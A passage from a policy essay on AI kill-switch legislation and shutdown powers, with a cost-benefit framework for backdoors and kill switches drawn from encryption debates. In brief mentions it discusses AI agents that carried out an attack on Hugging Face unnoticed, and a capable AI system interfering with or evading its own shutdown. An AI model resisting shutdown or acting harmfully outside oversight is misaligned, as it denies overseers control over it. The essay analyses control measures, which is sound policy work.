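None of this is binding yet. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority" into law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Anthropic welcomed the report, but the published part of its response mentioned independent evaluation, not the shutdown power. The British government has refused to mandate a kill switch.

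| Proposal | Duty to be able to stop a model | Government power to order it | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yes, for models the company directly controls | Only through a court | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Yes, after an incident | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes | No, the company decides | Blocked from fast passage in September 2026 |
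| FRONTIER Act | Mainly concerns audits and risk assessments | Yes, over development | Introduced in July 2026 |
| California's recommendations | Yes, with independent tests | Yes, in an emergency | Published in November 2026, not binding |

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

The closest thing to a test of a government shutdown order came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models with unusually advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all users.

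Export controls normally concern foreign countries and foreign nationals, but American customers lost access to the models too. A company that sells a service over the internet may not know every user's nationality, so shutting the service down for everyone can be the only sure way to comply with an order that restricts only some users. The shutdown also cut off people who used the models to find and repair security flaws.

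The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited these restrictions to support their bill. But the episode also weakens their case, because the government got the models shut down without a kill switch law, and Anthropic already had the technical means to do it. The bill would mainly add a clearer procedure, since export controls were not designed to stop a misbehaving AI system and would be awkward to use against a model causing harm inside the United States.

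The suspension is weaker evidence about emergencies because the restrictions were imposed over what the models could do, not over an attack in progress. They don't show how quickly officials could identify a rogue system and get its operator to stop it.

### The duty to be able to stop

Requiring companies to be able to stop their own hosted models seems fairly easy to justify. They already control the computers, so the requirement adds little to the attack surface. Its main benefit would come from testing, because a large model may run in several companies' data centres, and a shutdown that misses one leaves the model running. Engineers are more likely to discover a missed data centre in a drill than by discussing the plan. They should also check that a model can't interfere with its own shutdown.

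California's recommendations are stronger than the House bill on testing, because they call for regular independent tests. The House bill requires companies to "maintain a technical capability" but doesn't explicitly require a drill, though the secretary's rules might add one. The quality of the tests would depend on the testers. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The state's advisers suggested that officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

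An intruder or angry employee at an AI company might misuse a single command that stops a model everywhere, much as hackers used ordinary management commands to disable the KA-SAT modems. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would reduce this risk but make the shutdown somewhat slower. The damage would usually be easier to repair than in the KA-SAT attack, because stopping inference leaves the weights intact and the company can restart the service.

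### The power to order a shutdown

A government power to order a shutdown is harder to justify, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Executives might wait too long to act because their company loses revenue for every hour its model is off, while others may bear much of the harm from leaving it on, as Hugging Face did. A clear legal procedure would also save time that officials and company lawyers would otherwise spend arguing about who has authority. So far, however, the main examples involve companies that stopped their models when they learned of a problem or faced government restrictions. The power's extra benefit would come in a future case where a company refused or hesitated.

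Under the House bill, the government would issue an order and the company's staff would carry it out. The government would have no key and no direct connection to the model. This makes the power much safer than a licensing system for chips, because a hacker who broke into the Department of Homeland Security could not switch anything off. The hacker might send a forged order, and the bill doesn't specify how a company should verify an order, but a phone call to a known official could expose a forgery. Later rules that gave officials a direct connection to save time would remove this protection.

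False alarms are a more serious problem. For several days after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't know that its agents had carried it out. If officials had felt compelled to order a shutdown then, they might have chosen the wrong company and left the agents responsible running. Officials would also be under pressure to act. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

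A mistaken shutdown could disrupt many businesses at once, because thousands of products may depend on the same model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern soon after the House bill appeared. The bill partly addresses it by directing the secretary to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version is a sensible fallback if the fault is new, but it won't help if the older model shares the fault or hackers have taken over the company's systems. Businesses that can't tolerate an interruption would still need a second supplier or a way to work without AI.

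The secretary of homeland security is a political appointee, so the power could also be misused for political ends. An administration that wanted to punish an AI company could use a minor incident as a pretext, especially because the bill defines lost control broadly. The company might have to keep its model off for up to a week while the secretary considered its appeal, and for longer while a court did. The secretary would have to report the reasons for the shutdown to Congress, but the public might find it hard to judge the evidence, because the bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests.

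California's plan has better safeguards against this, especially the requirement to lift an order when the danger has passed. But many of the largest AI companies are based in the state, so a state order could interrupt a service that people use around the world. Foreign customers already worry about depending on the US government, and a second government with the power to shut down the same service would give them another reason to look for providers in other countries.

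A kill switch law could also make lawmakers think they have dealt with rogue AI when they have covered only part of the problem. A company that passes a shutdown test has shown that it can stop a model once it knows it should. In the Hugging Face case, that knowledge came a week late, so requiring better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented more harm than requiring a switch.

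## How can the benefit and the liability be weighed?

For a backdoor or kill switch meant for rare emergencies, a simple sum can weigh the harm it prevents in a single year against the harm it adds:

net value = p × r × H − q × L − K

- p is the chance that somebody will need the mechanism that year.
- H is the harm at stake if they do.
- r is the share of that harm the mechanism would prevent, beyond what the best alternative would prevent.
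- q is the chance that attackers capture the mechanism that year, or that its holder seriously misuses it.
- L is the loss this would cause.
- K is the yearly cost of running the mechanism, including false triggers.

Analysts use similar calculations for ordinary safety measures. An article in Slate gives the example of a crash barrier on a dangerous bend. The analyst multiplies the yearly chance of an accident, its cost and the reduction the barrier would bring, then compares the result with the price of the barrier. This calculation has no equivalent of q × L, because nobody can steal a crash barrier and use it to cause accidents elsewhere.

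As an example with invented numbers, suppose p is 5%, H is $10 billion and r is 0.4. The benefit then averages $200 million a year. Suppose K is $40 million, with $30 million for staff and equipment and $10 million for a false shutdown that costs $100 million and happens once a decade. Subtracting K leaves $160 million a year to set against the risk of capture. If L is $20 billion, the mechanism breaks even when q is 0.8% a year, or about one capture every 125 years.

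Police use access mechanisms far more often than once in 20 years, so for wiretaps or locked phones p becomes the number of cases a year. A thousand cases with $500,000 at stake in each would give the same $200 million benefit.

Break-even analysis calculates how large an unknown number would have to be for benefits to equal costs. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends it to officials who can't measure a benefit or a cost. In his example, the US Justice Department was considering rules on toilets for wheelchair users and could not put a price on their dignity. It calculated that one requirement would break even if users valued the added safety, independence and dignity at just under 5 cents a visit. Most people can judge whether dignity is worth that much, but it is much harder to judge whether a key has less than a 0.8% chance of being stolen.

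### When the targets learn to evade it

Suppose the mechanism's intended targets learn to avoid it, and r falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The benefit drops to $50 million a year, which leaves $10 million after running costs. The break-even value of q falls to 0.05%, or one capture every 2,000 years. If r fell below 0.08, the mechanism would be a net liability even if nobody could hack it.

Evasion can therefore matter as much as hacking. In this example, evasion costs $150 million a year, the same as raising q by 0.75 percentage points. It may also be more likely than hacking, because evading a mechanism only requires people to stop using the products that contain it, while hacking it requires defeating whoever guards it.

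A National Academies committee listed several ways to evade a mandate on encrypted phones. A suspect could install an app with its own encryption, keep using an old phone, hide messages inside pictures, or split a file between two devices so that neither part reveals anything. The committee could say only that some criminals, but not all, would bother. It also compared such evasion with hiding objects from a physical search. A skilled criminal can hide an object so well that police will never find it, but police still search houses because most criminals don't go to that much trouble.

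That is a good argument for access in ordinary criminal cases, but it works less well when a few careful offenders cause most of the harm. Suppose that 90 careless offenders cause $1 million of harm each and ten careful ones cause $40 million each. A mechanism that stopped just the 90 careless offenders would prevent only 18% of the harm. Most targets of a kill switch aimed at hostile governments or sophisticated smugglers would be careful.

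The harm can also move elsewhere. Mueller, in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, points out that a terrorist can switch from a protected target to an unprotected one of similar importance. The rise in Samsung thefts after Apple introduced its lock may be a milder example. If r is meant to measure the benefit to society, it should exclude harm that has only moved to another victim.

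### The attorney general's comparison

In July 2019 William Barr, then US attorney general, made a rougher comparison of this kind in a speech on encryption. He compared a world where consumers have 99% protection against cyber threats and police get 80% of the access they might seek with one where protection rises to 99.5% but police get no access. Barr thought the first was clearly the better choice. Lin (2019), in *William Barr Says One New and Important Thing*, believed this was the first time the Justice Department had acknowledged that it would ask the public to accept weaker security in return for access. Lin welcomed the change because "this is where the argument should be", and did not dispute Barr's figures.

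Barr offered the percentages only as an illustration, and they make mandated access look better than it is. Going from 99.5% to 99% protection doubles the share of threats that get through, from 0.5% to 1%. Zero is also too low for police access without a mandate, since police can hack some phones and get evidence from cloud backups. If those methods gave them half of what they wanted, a mandate that raised the figure to 80% would add 30 percentage points, not 80.

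Barr also said that consumer products don't protect nuclear launch codes. Schneier (2019), in *Attorney General Barr and Encryption*, replied that lawmakers, chief executives and nuclear power plant operators use the same phones as everyone else. If Schneier is right, L is much larger than it would be if only ordinary people's messages were at risk. A mandate could exempt products made for governments, but it would be hard to stop officials from carrying ordinary phones too.

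### One large loss or many small ones

The sum uses averages, which can make very different risks look the same. Suppose the $20 billion loss is spread over ten million devices, or $2,000 each. With one shared key and a q of 0.8%, the expected loss is $160 million a year. Now suppose each group of 1,000 devices has its own key, with an independent 0.8% chance of being stolen each year. Thieves would steal about 80 of the 10,000 keys a year, and each theft would cause a $2 million loss, so the expected annual loss would again be $160 million.

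With separate keys, society would pay roughly that amount every year and could budget for it. With a shared key, it would probably pay nothing for decades and then lose $20 billion at once. There might not be enough technicians and spare parts to repair ten million devices at the same time, so each would stay broken longer. If this doubled L to $40 billion, the break-even value of q would halve to 0.4%. The National Academies raise the same concern about exceptional access, where an unlikely failure could affect "many or even all users".

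With separate keys, officials could also soon learn from experience how often keys leak, because 80 would be stolen each year. But all of these advantages depend on the keys being independent. If one office kept all 10,000 in the same database, a single break-in could expose them all.

### Why q is so hard to estimate

A record without captures is weak evidence that q, the annual chance of capture, is low. If q were 5%, a system would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without a capture. Its operator would need about 373 years without one to show with 95% confidence that q was below 0.8%, and about 6,000 years to show that it was below 0.05%. Records from many similar systems could shorten the wait, but only if operators reliably noticed captures, and Vodafone did not notice the one in Athens for months.

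Even those calculations assume that q stays the same. Schneier, in *Security ROI*, argues that computer threats change too quickly for anyone to collect enough data about them. Wider use of the mechanism can also raise q, because attackers have more reason to target it. If the mechanism spreads from one million devices to ten million, L may grow tenfold. If q also doubled, the expected loss would be 20 times as large.

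An adversary also chooses when to strike. A foreign intelligence service that stole a shutdown key could keep it for years and use it on the first day of a war, when the damage would be greatest. An estimate of L based on an ordinary day would then be far too optimistic. The authorities might also need the mechanism that day and find they had lost control of it.

### Who gains and who pays

The sum combines everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. A kill switch in exported chips might give Americans security benefits worth $200 million a year while exposing foreign customers to $100 million a year in expected losses. The total is positive, but a hospital in Brazil would still have good reason to buy a different chip. An official who gets credit for the benefit and bears none of the losses may also be too optimistic about q. Sunstein thinks officials should take account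 of who gains and who loses, although this principle leaves open how much weight to give each group.

### Deterrence and catastrophe

A mechanism may also deter attacks without ever being used. Suppose the kill switch in the example discourages some attackers, reducing the yearly chance of an attack from 5% to 3%, and the best alternative would prevent nothing. Without the switch, expected harm was $500 million a year. With fewer attacks, and with the switch preventing 40% of the harm from those that remain, expected harm falls to $180 million. The benefit is now $320 million rather than $200 million, and the break-even value of q rises from 0.8% to 1.4%.

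Counting how often officials used the switch would miss any attacks it deterred, and deterrence would even make the switch look less useful because officials would need it less often. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Are we overspending on stopping terrorism?*, include deterrence when they ask what more than $1 trillion of extra American security spending would have had to achieve to be worth its cost. But claims of deterrence are hard to check, because if no attack happens, the switch may have discouraged one, or nobody may have been planning one. A switch also can't deter attackers who don't suspect that it exists, but disclosing it lets them learn what to evade.

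Very rare catastrophes are even harder to weigh. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an AI disaster costing $100 trillion, and a switch would prevent 40% of the harm. This adds $400 million to the yearly benefit, twice as much as everything else in the original example. If the chance is 1 in a million, it adds only $40 million. Nobody can tell from experience which probability is correct. Critics can likewise add a large liability by imagining an enemy who steals the switch and shuts down a country's hospitals and power grid. In ZDNet's *Security expert*, Schneier compares such calculations to "multiplying zero by infinity".

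Schneier's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011) reproduces a summary in which Mueller and Stewart accuse American officials of concentrating on worst cases and neglecting their probability. Sunstein gives a stylised example in which an agency buys $900 million of airport scanners, noting that a single terrorist attack could cost far more. Whether the scanners are justified also depends on how much they reduce the chance of an attack. They would have to cut it by at least 9 percentage points over their lifetime if an attack would cost $10 billion, or by 0.9 points if it would cost $100 billion.

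A kill switch might not work in the catastrophe its supporters fear. An AI system capable of causing a $100 trillion disaster might be better than most at avoiding a shutdown, so r could be much lower than in an ordinary incident. Critics may similarly overestimate L, because an enemy able to steal the switch might be able to cause much of the same damage without it.

### The National Academies' questions

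The National Academies committee proposed eight questions for judging access to encrypted data. Most of them help to estimate a term in the sum, but some concern things that it leaves out:

| What the committee asks about | Where the answer fits |
|---|---|
| Whether the approach gives access at the scale, speed and reliability its supporters want, and for how long | r |
| How it affects the security of the device or data, and cybersecurity more broadly | q and L |
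| How it affects the privacy and rights of suspects and everyone else | Partly L, but some rights have no obvious price |
| How it affects trade, competitiveness and innovation | K, plus lost sales if L counts only security losses |
| What it costs, and who pays | K, though the sum ignores who pays |
| Whether it fits existing law and other government aims | Outside the sum |
| How other countries affect it, and how it affects them | r if users can switch to foreign products; L if foreign users are exposed |
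| Whether anyone can oversee and evaluate it effectively | q, and better evidence about every other term |

The committee wrote these questions about access, so kill switches require some additional ones. The most important is what happens if a switch activates by mistake, including whether equipment can stop safely and how quickly it can restart.

FCW's *Inconclusive encryption report straddles ongoing policy debate* (2018) notes that the report deliberately avoided a firm conclusion. The committee doesn't say how to trade one answer against another, so two people could agree on the answers to all eight questions and still disagree about whether to go ahead. The sum does weigh them against each other, at least for whatever people can express in money, but somebody who used only the sum might forget to ask whether the mechanism was legal.

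The National Academies also say that a flaw doesn't necessarily rule out an option, and that the questions are easier to apply to a specific proposal than to a vague one. If a government demands "lawful access" without describing a mechanism, critics have no basis for estimating q.

### Are the numbers worse than nothing?

The break-even value of 0.8% is calculated from five invented numbers rather than measured, so someone who wanted a different answer could get it by changing any of them slightly. Schneier's *Security ROI* gives the example of a company that would lose $20 million from an embarrassing incident. If the annual odds of the incident are 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, but if they are 1 in 1,000, it is $20,000. A company that can't tell which odds are right can't use the calculation to set its security budget.

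Governments have sometimes found the benefits of security measures too uncertain to weigh against their costs. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House budget office left nearly all homeland security rules out of its yearly totals of costs and benefits because estimates of the likelihood and severity of a future attack were "conjectural". The Department of Homeland Security would also write the rules under the AI Kill Switch Act, so those might be just as hard to assess.

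Sunstein replies that officials make a trade-off whether or not they write it down. A government that accepts the other numbers in the example is acting as if q were above 0.8% if it rejects the mechanism, and as if q were lower if it approves it. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people see which one they disagree with. Estimates for financial rules can also vary enormously, but *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* argues that a wide range is no reason to reject cost-benefit analysis altogether, since some values within the range may turn out to be implausible.

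Using ranges is more honest than choosing a single number. Stewart and Mueller did this in a study of aviation security, replacing single estimates of risk reduction and losses with probability distributions. Even a small table can help. This one shows the net value in the invented example, in millions of dollars a year:

| | q = 0.1% | q = 0.5% | q = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4 | +140 | +60 | −240 |
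| r = 0.2 | +40 | −40 | −340 |
| r = 0.1 | −10 | −90 | −390 |

If r is 0.1, the mechanism isn't worth having at any of these values of q, so it would make sense to study evasion before arguing about key storage. As with CSET's simulation of chip tracking, however, trying more values can't correct a mistake in the model. Sunstein also accepts that break-even analysis may not settle a decision when officials can't set an upper or lower limit on the unknown number. In that case it mainly helps them say what information is missing.

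### Who should bear the burden of proof?

When the evidence is too weak to settle the question, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Keys Under Doormats* puts it on governments that want access, while Barr put it on the critics. He said the real question was whether an access mechanism made a product's remaining risk "materially greater", and that his department did not believe anyone could demonstrate this.

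The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the government is that it controls much of the evidence. Police and prosecutors are best placed to count the investigations that encryption has defeated, but the National Academies found that their data were incomplete and that no system existed for collecting such figures, especially at state and local level. Intelligence agencies may also know about undisclosed breaches. If critics had to prove their case, officials could win by collecting and publishing nothing. The government also wants to impose a risk on people who may not be able to refuse it, and nobody can recall their data once it has leaked. The Mercatus Center, writing about security rules after the September 11 attacks, said that government owed citizens a transparent account of how much security they got for the values they gave up.

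The best opposing argument is that there is no neutral starting point. Technology companies changed the balance when they turned on strong encryption by default, without having to prove that the benefits outweighed the harm to investigations. *AG Barr* (Young, 2019), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces a speech in which Barr said that this was "a decision for society to make", not one for companies alone. A murder that police could have prevented is also at least as irreversible as a data leak. And a strict burden of proof might be impossible to meet, since no government can wait 373 years to show that a key is safe. With dangerous AI systems, conclusive proof that a kill switch was needed might come only after a disaster.

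The government's control of the evidence seems the most persuasive of these points, because it matters even if the harms on both sides are equally serious. But it supports a duty to collect and publish evidence and give reasons, not a duty to prove that nothing can go wrong. It would be reasonable to require officials to describe a specific mechanism, compare it with the best alternative, estimate how many of the mechanism's targets would evade it, and explain why they expect q to be below the break-even value. Companies should also have to justify refusing a measure that adds little risk, such as testing an off-switch they already control.

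A trial on a few thousand devices could provide some of this evidence. It would show how often the mechanism went off by mistake and whether its targets quickly found a way around it. It would show much less about q, because a foreign intelligence service that found a flaw during the trial would have a strong reason to keep it secret until the mechanism was in millions of devices.
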